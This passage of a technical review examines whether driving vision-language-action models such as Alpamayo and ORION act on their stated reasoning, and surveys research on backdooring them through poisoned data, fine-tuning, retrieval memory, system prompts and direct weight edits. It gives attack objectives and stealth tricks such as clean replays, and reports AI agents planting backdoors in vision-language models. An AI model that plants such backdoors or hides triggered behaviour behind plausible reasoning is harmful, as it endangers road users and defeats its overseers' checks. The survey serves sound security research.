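where x is the input (the images, the car's recent motion and any text), c is the reasoning trace and a is the trajectory. Since x also appears in the second step, the model can get the path straight from the images and more or less ignore what it has just written. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess from recorded traces, from mechanistic faithfulness, which holds only if the trace really is a step in computing the action. Showing the latter takes an intervention, such as changing the trace and seeing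 what happens to the path.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, found a strong association between changes in Alpamayo-R1's explanation and changes in its path. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenes and repeated each one with image noise, fog, darkness or glare. The path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as much, when it changed. Their formula appears to add up the differences over all 64 waypoints, in which case 21.8 metres works out at about 2.7 metres per waypoint. The model's paths were also about 12% more accurate on average with reasoning switched on.

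The association is a useful warning sign, but it does not show that the explanation affected the car's path, because a foggy image could change both. Darkness changed 39% of the explanations but added only 5 centimetres to the average error. As the authors acknowledge, the test with the reasoning switched off changed more than the content of the reasoning, because it also shortened the model's output to a single token.

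In the driving simulator CARLA, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber replaced the model's reasoning with their own text and kept everything else the same. As a control, they fed each model's own text back in, which changed nothing. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian made Alpamayo 1.5 plan to travel 0.35 metres less over two seconds, and text about a car made it plan to travel 0.39 metres less. Text that called for acceleration made it plan to travel 0.08 metres more. When the researchers kept inserting the text about a car as the vehicle drove, it was 20 metres behind its position in an undisturbed run after 5.9 seconds.

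Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text indicating that the road was clear. Without the inserted text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. They conclude that words can override the images when the obstacle is easy to miss. Four runs per condition is very few, and Alpamayo learned from real roads, so simulated images probably weaken its vision and exaggerate the influence of the text. The researchers treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

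ORION gave a very different result, even though its stated intentions matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. A piece of its own reasoning that led to braking shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres. So the text affects ORION's path, but the text's meaning does not seem to.

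Manalu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real driving scenes. They deleted the reasoning or rewrote it to state a different decision, then measured how far the path moved on average. Because any rewording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

| Model and test set | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
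|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' results. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even in Alpamayo 1.5, which reacted most to a rewritten decision, the rewrite moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. But blanking the cameras is an extreme change to compare against, and the rewritten decision still moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

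Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report some evidence on the other side in *CausalDriveBench*. When they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with rationales that called for contradictory behaviour, the path did not change. They tested only one scene, so this shows that the model can ignore its text, but not how often it does. In a larger experiment, they asked 13 models questions about cause and effect in traffic, such as whether removing a parked car would alter the driver's behaviour. Models that answered well were no better at predicting the path (correlation −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 scored 37% on the questions, below the 46% expected from random guessing.

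Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path ended on the side it had stated. When Alpamayo 1.5 stated that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202. Alpamayo's score may understate how well its path follows its statements, because many of them concern small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road that curves right still ends up to the right. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem and measured paths against the lane instead. A high score is also weak evidence that the stated decision controls the path, since rewriting AutoVLA's decision barely moved its path.

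ReasonBreak, the attack by Teymoorianfard and colleagues that garbles the spelling and capitalisation of a text command, tests the link between reasoning and path by changing an input to both, rather than editing the reasoning directly. With up to 100 attempts per scene, the researchers substantially changed the reasoning in 84% of scenes for the original Alpamayo and 42% for Alpamayo 1.5. They made the path at least a metre worse in 34% and 12% of scenes, respectively. When attacks on the original model's reasoning succeeded, the collision rate of its planned paths fell slightly, from 8.6% to 7.7%. Successful attacks on the path raised the rate from about 10% to 16%.

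In the closed-loop simulations, the attackers had one random attempt per decision. The car strayed by more than the researchers' threshold in 72% of runs with the original model and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. Correctly spelled malicious commands had almost no effect, so the models were reacting more to the garbling than to the meaning.

Most of these results suggest that the words have a real but limited influence on Alpamayo 1.5, greatest when the images are ambiguous, and that their meaning matters very little in ORION and AutoVLA. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it responded three to five times more strongly to inserted text than Alpamayo-R1 did, so training can apparently strengthen the link between the words and the driving. A stronger link makes the trace more informative, but it also lets false reasoning affect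 braking. In robot arms, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, used printed patches to change a model's reasoning and so redirect its actions.

### What reading the text can reveal

Comparing the trace with the path can catch some bad decisions. Yu and colleagues examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged 100 of the traces reliable, meaning that they described the scene correctly, proposed something safe and made sense. In 26 of those 100 cases, the path did not match the trace. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore worth investigating, although most were harmless and the comparison would have missed the two unsafe paths that matched their traces.

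The traces that Yu and colleagues rejected are a bigger obstacle to finding a backdoor. In 43 of the 150 cases, the trace cited something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so this is not the error rate of ordinary driving. Still, a backdoored model that brakes at its trigger and cites a car that isn't there would look much like a model making an ordinary mistake.

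The text may also look normal. Yu and colleagues cite work by Severi and colleagues on poisoned language models that act on a backdoor while writing harmless-looking reasoning. A driving model could do the same, particularly one like ORION, whose planner never receives the text. Where the text helps determine the path, as in Alpamayo 1.5, a payload that works through the reasoning is more likely to appear in it, for instance as an instruction to accelerate towards a red light. Even then, the reasoning might not mention the balloon or other trigger.

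Changing the scene and rerunning the model is more informative than reading the model's explanation. In more than 400 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, then ran the model again. The new reasoning traces consistently stopped mentioning the object, but the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre they described. An engineer who suspects that a particular object triggers a backdoor can use the same method, and should compare the paths before and after, because the explanation can change while the driving stays the same.

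## How a backdoor gets into a driving model

In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, the red balloon reaches the car through its camera, but the model had been trained to accelerate when it sees a balloon before the carmaker received it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* classifies a backdoor by where the attacker planted it, even if the trigger later comes through the camera. By that classification, the balloon attack is a supply-chain attack, and better camera protection would not have stopped it.

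An attacker can plant a backdoor at any step in building, storing, or installing a driving model. The developer usually starts from a base model, a general VLM that someone else has trained, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on driving examples. The developer may add a retrieval memory and a system prompt, the instructions that the software puts before every query. The finished weights (the model's parameters) are then stored until the developer installs them.

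| Where the backdoor enters | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | A model upload that developers will pick, or web pages that end up in the base model's training text | Any contact with the carmaker |
| Third-party fine-tune | Control of the training, as a hired supplier or as the publisher of an attractive model | Access to the car |
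| Bought or crowd-sourced driving data | The ability to add or alter some recordings or labels | Access to the model or the training run |
| Retrieval memory | The ability to add entries | Access to the car's live inputs |
| Standing instructions | Control of the system prompt | Access to weights and training data |
| Direct edit to the weights | Write access to the stored file, or a tampered copy that someone downloads | Training data and a training run |

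### Models and data from outside

An attacker has the most freedom when a developer uses a model that a third party has fine-tuned. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie et al., 2024) describes a set of attacks called BALD. The attacker fine-tunes a general language model on driving decisions, plants a backdoor during training and uploads the model to a public hub, where its good scores attract users. Developers have a reason to want fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 48% of the study's nuScenes cases before fine-tuning, and a version fine-tuned without a backdoor did so in 72%.

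The base model's components can come from several suppliers. LLaVA-1.5, one of the VLMs that Ni and colleagues attacked, joins the image encoder CLIP to a language model such as Vicuna. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 usually leaves the encoder frozen, so a backdoor in the encoder would probably reach the finished model intact. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also describes encoders as a supply-chain risk.

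Even an honest publisher may have trained its model on text that an attacker wrote. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one common training set.

An attacker who can only contribute driving data has less control, because the developer decides how to use it. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this kind of attack by altering part of DriveLM, a public collection of driving images with questions and answers. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but say the feasibility of this is less well studied. If a carmaker uses a large model with a backdoor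 to label its recordings, the attacker's answers could also enter the training set without a human contributor.

### The attacker's training objective

An attacker who controls training wants the model to learn the payload and to keep its normal behaviour. Ni and colleagues combine the two in a weighted sum. In simplified notation it is

L(θ) = α · L_trig(θ) + (1 − α) · L_clean(θ),

where

L_trig(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(ŷ | x̂, q) and L_clean(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x, q).

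Here θ denotes the trainable parameters, q is the driving question, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to an answer. In the triggered loss, x̂ is a road image with the trigger object in it and ŷ is an answer that contains the payload. In the clean loss, x is the same image before the attacker added the object, and y is the original model's answer. Each sum runs over the training samples. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between the payload and normal behaviour. Training searches for the θ that minimises L. Both losses have the same form as the imitation loss that honest VLA developers use.

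A hypothetical example shows what the clean loss does. The training data is one triggered image and its clean counterpart, and α is 0.5. One model has learned the trigger, so it gives probability 0.9 to the payload when the balloon is there and 0.9 to the normal answer when it isn't. Since −log 0.9 is about 0.105, its total loss is 0.105. Another model recommends acceleration on both images with probability 0.9, leaving only 0.1 for the normal answer. Its clean loss is 2.303, so its total is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303, or about 1.2. The lower loss steers training towards the model that has learned the trigger. With α at 1, the clean loss disappears, both models have a loss of 0.105, and nothing pushes training towards the one whose backdoor stays hidden.

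Ni and colleagues ran this comparison with real models. They trained some models on triggered samples alone and others on triggered samples plus their clean counterparts, which they call "replays". The table gives the false activation rate on ordinary road images.

| Trigger and payload | With clean counterparts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Football, sudden braking | 1.1% | 100% |
| Football, sudden acceleration | 0.5% | 100% |
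| Balloon, sudden braking | 0.3% | 96.3% |
| Balloon, sudden acceleration | 0.3% | 99.9% |

Models trained without the counterparts braked or accelerated at nearly everything. The counterparts made the payload somewhat less reliable when the trigger was present, but they also made the attack hard to notice.

Even with the counterparts, the false activation rate was 35% to 83% when every payload answer used the same stock sentence. Ni and colleagues suspect that the model over-learned the sentence. They avoided this by having a language model write a payload answer to suit each image.

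### Three aims

Jiao and colleagues set out what a successful backdoor has to achieve as three separate minimisations. With θ₀ for the clean model, θ′ for the backdoored one, t for the trigger and ℓ for a measure of how far apart two responses are, they come to

1. minimise ℓ(M_θ′(q, t), r_attack), so that the payload fires when the trigger is present;
2. minimise ℓ(M_θ′(q), M_θ₀(q)), so that the backdoored model behaves like the clean one when the trigger is absent;
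3. minimise ℓ(M_θ₀(q, t), M_θ₀(q)), so that the trigger has no effect on a clean model.

Here M is the model's response and r_attack is the response the attacker wants. The paper's version also includes worked examples in the prompt. The triggered and clean losses in Ni and colleagues' objective correspond to the first two aims. The third involves only the clean model, which the attacker isn't changing, so it limits the choice of trigger. A phrase that confuses any language model would show up in ordinary testing.

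The third aim also rules out attacks such as CHAI, whose signs change the behaviour of an unmodified model. Jiao and colleagues tested whether their trigger words met this aim by adding them to the inputs of cleanly fine-tuned models. Accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points in a motorway simulator and by up to 8 points on nuScenes, so the words met the aim only roughly on the harder nuScenes data.

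The second aim is hardest to meet when the trigger is a whole scene rather than a word, because the model may also react to scenes that merely resemble the trigger. In an early version of the attack on GPT-3.5, the payload fired in 96% of these near-miss scenes. Adding near-miss scenes with correct decisions to the training data cut the false activations but also suppressed much of the payload. When the attackers also gave the triggered and near-miss cases differently structured reasoning, the false activation rate fell to 12% and the payload still mostly worked. Testers therefore have some chance of exposing a scene-triggered backdoor with near-miss scenes, even in the refined version of the attack.

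### How much poison it takes

Ni and colleagues trained their model on 3,000 triggered samples and 3,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 50%. A supplier can use a rate this high because nobody else sees the training set. Someone who slips samples into another company's data needs a much lower rate, and several studies have looked for the lowest one that works.

With word triggers, Jiao and colleagues needed to poison only 7.5% of the fine-tuning samples to get close to 100% success on LLaMA2 and GPT-3.5. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a 10% poisoning rate on a driving VLM. Poisoning rates are lower for VLAs that control robot arms. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.2% success in simulation with under 2% of the data poisoned.

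*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) lowered the poisoning rate to 1%. The payload was demanding because the robot had to carry out a whole different task, such as picking up a cup when told to pick up a bowl. The robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered trials, averaged over four vision-language-action models and four sets of simulated tasks. The attack also worked on a real robot.

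For the 1% figure, Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and runs the training. They tuned the trigger object's texture, position and size against the model, then separated the updates from clean and poisoned samples so that the clean majority would not outweigh the poisoned samples. Two earlier attacks, which only mixed poisoned samples with clean ones, averaged between 8% and 18% on each of the four models at the same rate. Those lower numbers are a better guide to what a dishonest data supplier could do with 1% of the recordings.

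Whether a backdoor works may also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every model size, though 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

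The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned samples with 100,000 clean samples as with 1,000.

If a similar rule held for driving data, large datasets would offer much less protection than the percentages suggest. For the 3.7 million reasoning traces behind NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, 1% would be 37,000 traces, whereas 250 would be about 0.007%. The figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to cars, though, because the models in the from-scratch experiments handled only text, and their payload was gibberish, which is simpler to learn than a well-timed manoeuvre. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and argues that attackers' main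 difficulty is getting their data into the training set.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely weakened the poison, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made the poison work. In one experiment, a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists from requests without the name to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of test questions that mentioned the name and on none that didn't.

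Adding correctly labelled images also strengthened a backdoor in a small image classifier. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled as 7. After training on 500 of them, the classifier read 9.8% of patched digits outside that range as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, raised this to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned samples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with the odd behaviour. It tends to credit the task. Clean samples show the task without the odd behaviour, and the credit moves to the trigger. Their formula for the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

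L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing what it has learned about the task and about the trigger. (This L is a share, unlike the loss above.)

With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned samples, L is about 3% with no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean samples raises it to 76%, but if those samples are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3%. The researchers chose a and c for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% does not test the formula. Its general shape does match the experiments, including the finding that replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to 0%.

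This result and that of Ni and colleagues probably show the same effect, although they look like opposites. Without clean samples, the model ties the behaviour to the task. Ni and colleagues tested their model on driving advice, the task it had trained on, so the payload appeared in nearly every answer. Clarke and colleagues tested theirs on unrelated questions, and the payload appeared in none of the answers.

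Carmakers may find it hard to vet outside data. An engineer might fine-tune a test model on a purchased batch, find nothing wrong, and then mix the batch with the company's own recordings. Those recordings would be clean, closely matched and free of the trigger, which is the kind of data that strengthened the poison most. Clarke and colleagues raise a related concern about distilling a model from several specialised teachers, where one teacher's domain could act as the trigger.

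This evidence comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, not from driving. With fewer than about 500 poisoned samples, no amount of clean data helped Qwen3-8B learn the behaviour. With enough poisoned samples, the other language model learned it without any clean data.

### Routes that need no training

The remaining entry points, such as a retrieval memory, don't depend on a training run at the moment of attack. In Jiao and colleagues' attack through the memory, the attacker first fine-tunes the model to respond to a trigger word, then inserts that word into an accurate description of a traffic scene and adds the description to the memory. When the car meets a similar scene, the system retrieves the entry and the word sets off the payload. An engineer reading the entry would find nothing false in it. The attack works only if the system retrieves the entry, which it did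 reliably for a rare and detailed scene but in only about a third of the nuScenes tests for a more ordinary one.

An attacker with access to the memory but not the model has a harder time. Jiao and colleagues tried BadChain, an existing attack that puts malicious worked examples in the prompt, on models fine-tuned for driving on clean data. It succeeded in 6% to 48% of cases, compared with an average above 85% on general reasoning tasks with models that had no such fine-tuning. Systems like DiLu, which gives GPT-3.5 retrieved cases but no driving-specific training, may therefore be more vulnerable. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) poisoned the examples supplied to a GPT-3.5 model and reports that the attack affected a beta version of an unnamed vendor's commercial self-driving vehicle, which had been asked to stop behind a box.

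Planting a backdoor in the model's standing instructions, or system prompt, is simpler still. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot whose language model runs as a remote service. The customer sends sensor summaries and receives commands, but never sees the system prompt. The attacker is the service provider, who adds one conditional rule to that prompt. The trigger is a particular sequence of the robot's own recent movements, which the software records and passes to the model as context, so nothing unusual has to appear in front of the sensors. The payload is an emergency stop.

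Researchers tested three language models on simulated four-legged robots that had to find their way out of a room. The attack stopped the robot in 269 of the 270 trials where a trigger was planned. In the other, the robot left the room before the trigger was due. Without the trigger, the robots completed the task in 80% to 100% of trials.

Those figures show that large language models will follow a planted rule, which is not very surprising, since developers train them to follow written rules. They are less informative about how the attack would work in practice. The researchers inserted the trigger sequence into the robot's history by hand, so the study doesn't establish how often it would arise naturally. They also didn't run a controller without the planted rule, so they could have missed a small loss of ordinary performance.

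A backdoor is usually defined as learned behavior, so a rule in a prompt fits the definition only loosely. *StepTrigger* (2026) still counts persistent instructions as a way to plant a backdoor, alongside data poisoning and fine-tuning, because the rule is in place before the cue appears.

Driving VLAs have system prompts too. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) found a fixed one in NVIDIA's published code, a single sentence that tells the model to act as a safe and accurate driving assistant. Someone who can edit the code could plant a malicious rule there, though anyone who reads the code would see it. It is also uncertain whether a driving VLA would obey the rule. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that correctly spelled malicious commands had almost no effect on Alpamayo. This evidence is only suggestive, because they gave the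 commands as navigation text and not in the system prompt. Still, a VLA trained to output paths may follow written rules much less faithfully than a general chatbot does.

The newest method edits the weights directly. Dabholkar and colleagues gave AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 models, a VLM's weights and a written goal. The agents had to design a faint image pattern as the trigger and change the weights so that the pattern produced a chosen output. The researchers did not allow any training. A scoring program reported how often the trigger produced that output and how well the model still performed on clean images, which correspond to the first two of BALD's aims.

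The agents planted backdoors in all five VLMs for less than $30 per model. Where the paper reports times, they took one to two and a half hours. They altered under 0.03% of the weights, often by taking over neurons that were almost inactive on ordinary images. The attack success rate was 93% to 100% on the three models that screen images for unsafe content and 78% to 100% on the two that read text in documents. Scores on clean images hardly changed. Anthropic's safety filters blocked one run, and the agents completed the others.

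None of the five was a driving model, and the result may not carry over to cars. The trigger was a change of at most four brightness levels per pixel, added to the image file. An attacker targeting a moving car wouldn't have that file, so a pattern that faint would have to survive printing, distance, weather and the camera's processing, unless the attacker had access to the camera feed. Even in the digital tests, the trigger became less reliable on tall, narrow images. An agent could perhaps build a backdoor around a visible object instead, but Dabholkar and colleagues didn't try it.

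The kind of access does carry over. An attacker can download a model, alter it and upload it again, perhaps under a name that differs by one letter. An insider or intruder can alter the copy in a company's storage. Both attacks used to require expertise in training models and a set of poisoned samples. The same technique can also be used for defense. An agent that inspected the edited models flagged every one of them.

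### Would a carmaker be exposed?

Most of these experiments give the attacker a lot of access. In Ni and colleagues' experiments the attacker supplies the whole model, in Jiao and colleagues' the attacker controls the fine-tuning, and the 1% result for robots also requires control of training. A carmaker that trains its models in-house, on recordings from its own fleet, would seem to block all of these attackers.

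The objection is strong for the developers with the best-documented systems. Waymo trained its Driving VLM using Gemini, which comes from Google, a company in the same corporate group. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the model of that name is built on Cosmos-Reason, a VLM that NVIDIA had trained further on data from physical settings, including driving. Neither developer started from weights uploaded by a stranger. XPeng has published too little about its second-generation VLA for outsiders to tell where its initial weights came from.

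Few companies train everything themselves. A carmaker that adopts Alpamayo, or distils a small model from it, relies on NVIDIA's weights and training data. Carmakers have good reason to use NVIDIA's models. On LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason scored 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of about the same size, and 59.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. A company without its own equivalent of Gemini or Cosmos-Reason will be tempted to download a base model, and that model will have learned from text and images that nobody has fully checked.

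Relying on outside parts does not necessarily make a carmaker easy to attack. NVIDIA is a known supplier with a lot to lose, unlike an anonymous account on a model hub. In-house fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor that came with the base model. Further training on 3,000 clean samples cut the success rate of Ni and colleagues' football backdoor to almost nothing. Ni and colleagues play this down as a defence because it takes about as much work as fine-tuning a clean model, which companies that buy finished models want to avoid, but a carmaker that trains in-house does that work anyway. The protection is only partial. Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade slowly and at uneven speeds under clean training, and they cite other work in which larger models retained them better.

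An attacker with full control of training looks like a realistic threat to a company that buys a finished model, such as a small shuttle operator or a robot maker. For a large carmaker, the more plausible threats are outside data that has been partly poisoned, a tampered download and a dishonest employee. The most relevant evidence for these threats comes from research outside driving, on text models (Souly and colleagues) and on image-screening and document-reading models (Dabholkar and colleagues).

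## Experiments with hidden triggers for dangerous driving decisions

Researchers first planted backdoors in language models for driving in 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the reported success rates may not hold for the models now reaching cars. The experiments are more useful for showing which triggers a driving model can learn and how much access an attacker needs for each. Most of the researchers scored the model's written answer or chosen manoeuvre, and only one team tried its attack on a full-size vehicle.

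### Everyday objects in front of the camera

Ni and colleagues called the red balloon attack BadVLMDriver. They used five trigger objects that a car might pass in a street: a balloon, a traffic cone, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. The payload was a recommendation to either brake or accelerate suddenly. They planted every combination of trigger and payload in two general-purpose VLMs from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, for a total of 20 test cases.

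The test set consisted of 1,000 nuScenes images held out from training, along with copies of them to which an image-editing model had added the trigger object. The attack success rate was measured on the edited copies and the false activation rate on the originals. For each image, the VLM was asked about the safe action and answered in text. The table gives the results for sudden acceleration.

| Trigger object | LLaVA-1.5, success | LLaVA-1.5, false activation | MiniGPT-4, success | MiniGPT-4, false activation |
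|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 89.5% | 1.1% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Traffic cone | 87.6% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 0.0% |
| Rose | 70.1% | 1.8% | 60.7% | 0.3% |
| Football | 65.2% | 0.5% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| Fire hydrant | 57.8% | 2.1% | 64.7% | 0.0% |

The attack that triggers sudden braking worked about as often, in 57% to 89% of pictures, but braking may have been the correct response in some of them. In one of the paper's examples, the clean LLaVA-1.5 recommends stopping for a football in the street. The paper has no figures for how often the clean models gave either payload on the edited pictures.

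LLaVA-1.5 was easier to attack than MiniGPT-4, with an average success rate of 74% for acceleration compared with 67%. Ni and colleagues think this is because their training could adjust the language part of LLaVA-1.5 but not that of MiniGPT-4.

The paper reports two results for LLaVA-1.5 with a balloon as the trigger for sudden acceleration. In the main results, the attack succeeds 89.5% of the time, with a false activation rate of 1.1%. In a later comparison of training methods, the figures are 83.3% and 0.3%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may just come from separate training runs. At two queries a second, a model with the 1.1% rate would recommend acceleration without the trigger about 79 times an hour, and one with the 0.3% rate about 22 times. The backdoor would be harder to detect in MiniGPT-4, which never recommended sudden acceleration for the 1,000 ordinary pictures.

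The cone trigger with the braking payload on LLaVA-1.5 had the highest false activation rate in the set, 3.7%. Ordinary nuScenes images sometimes contain real cones, so some of these activations may be the backdoor working as intended. Common roadside objects are poor triggers for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because they can set off the backdoor by accident.

The model might also have learned to react to the faint traces that editing can leave, and not to the balloon, because the triggered training images were edited with the same method as the test images. The best evidence against this is a second test, in which Ni and colleagues showed the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 real photographs, some their own and others from the internet. The model recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 photographs of people holding balloons, which puts the true rate for such photographs at roughly 85%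 to 96%. So the model had learned something about balloons that carried over from rather unrealistic edited images to real ones.

The cone and football sets were smaller, with 25 photographs each according to the paper. Success ranged from 65% to 92% across the three objects and both payloads. A rate of 65% is impossible with 25 photographs, since each counts for four percentage points, but it would fit 13 successes out of 20. The appendix does list 20 newly collected cone photographs, plus five from nuScenes. Failures were more likely in cluttered scenes, such as one full of bicycles.

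Every photograph in this second test contained a trigger, so the 0.3% false activation rate that the paper's introduction pairs with the 92% can only come from the nuScenes pictures. The researchers did not report tests with similar objects, such as a blue balloon or a red umbrella. The results therefore don't show whether the model reacts specifically to red balloons or to most people holding something bright. The broader reaction would be easier for a carmaker to discover.

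Standard benchmarks would not have exposed the backdoor. On VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday pictures, the clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.83 and the backdoored versions scored between 79.55 and 79.68. VQAv2 doesn't test driving, though, so these scores don't show whether the backdoored models still gave good driving advice.

A success rate per photograph also differs from a success rate per encounter. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian for two seconds and queries its VLM four times. If the four answers were independent, a model with 92% success would recommend acceleration all four times in about 72% of encounters, and at least once in nearly all of them. In practice the answers would be correlated, because a background that hides the balloon in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Ni and colleagues did not connect their models to a planner, a simulator or a vehicle, so they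 could not test whether a car would speed up.

### Words, scenes and stored cases

An object in view is only one kind of trigger. Jiao and colleagues compared three kinds in BALD, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They attacked GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and Google's PaLM2, all of which newer models have replaced. The attacks were meant for systems that, like DiLu, give the language model a written description of the scene, so none of the models received images.

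The researchers used two sets of driving problems. In the first, from a motorway simulator, the description gives the number of seconds before a collision in each of two lanes, and the correct answer is the lane with more time. The payload is to choose the wrong lane. In one example, the model chooses a lane with 1.2 seconds to a collision over one with 4.2. In the second set, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of nuScenes city scenes, and the model had to choose whether to speed up, slow down, carry on, or change lane to the left or right. The payload is to accelerate towards an obstacle.

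The word trigger is a rare phrase that the attacker inserts into the model's prompt while the car is running. The scene trigger is something the attacker arranges on the road, in this case a grey rubbish bin in the lane. The memory trigger combines the two, since a similar scene makes the system retrieve a stored case that contains the phrase. The table shows how often each trigger produced the payload.

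| Trigger and test set | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 | PaLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, motorway | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Words, city | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scene, motorway | 95.1% | 74.2% | 100% |
| Scene, city | 78.0% | 86.0% | 36.0% |
| Memory, motorway | 100% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Memory, city | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |

Word triggers always worked and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they require the most access at the moment of attack. Someone who can insert words into the prompt of a moving car could perhaps change the model's answer directly, so the word trigger seems most useful as part of the memory attack.

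The scene trigger, the one a stranger could set off by leaving a bin in the road, was less reliable. The abstract reports success rates above 65% and up to 90%, but the paper's full results range from 36% to 100%, with an average of 78%. Both extremes come from PaLM2. On the motorway, it produced the payload in every triggered scene, but also in 42% of near-miss scenes, where the bin had a different colour or was replaced by another object. In the city, it did so in 36% of triggered scenes and only 2% of near misses. PaLM2 seems to have learned a rule that was too broad on the motorway and too narrow in the city. The other two models produced the payload in 12% to 23% of near misses.

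Scene triggers also made the models worse at ordinary motorway driving. GPT-3.5 with the backdoor chose the correct lane 78% of the time, compared with 100% for a version Jiao and colleagues had fine-tuned on clean data. PaLM2 fell from 99% to 81%, and LLaMA2 from 100% to 94%. A company with its own clean version would notice a drop of that size, but one that compared the backdoored GPT-3.5 only with the general model, which scored 69%, would see an improvement. In the city tests, the gap was two to four answers in 50, which is too small to reveal the backdoor.

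The scene results probably overstate how often the attack would succeed on a real road, because the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the bin whenever it turned a simulated picture into text, even if it could not find one. In a real car, the perception software would have to detect the bin, get its colour right and include both in the description before the backdoor could be triggered.

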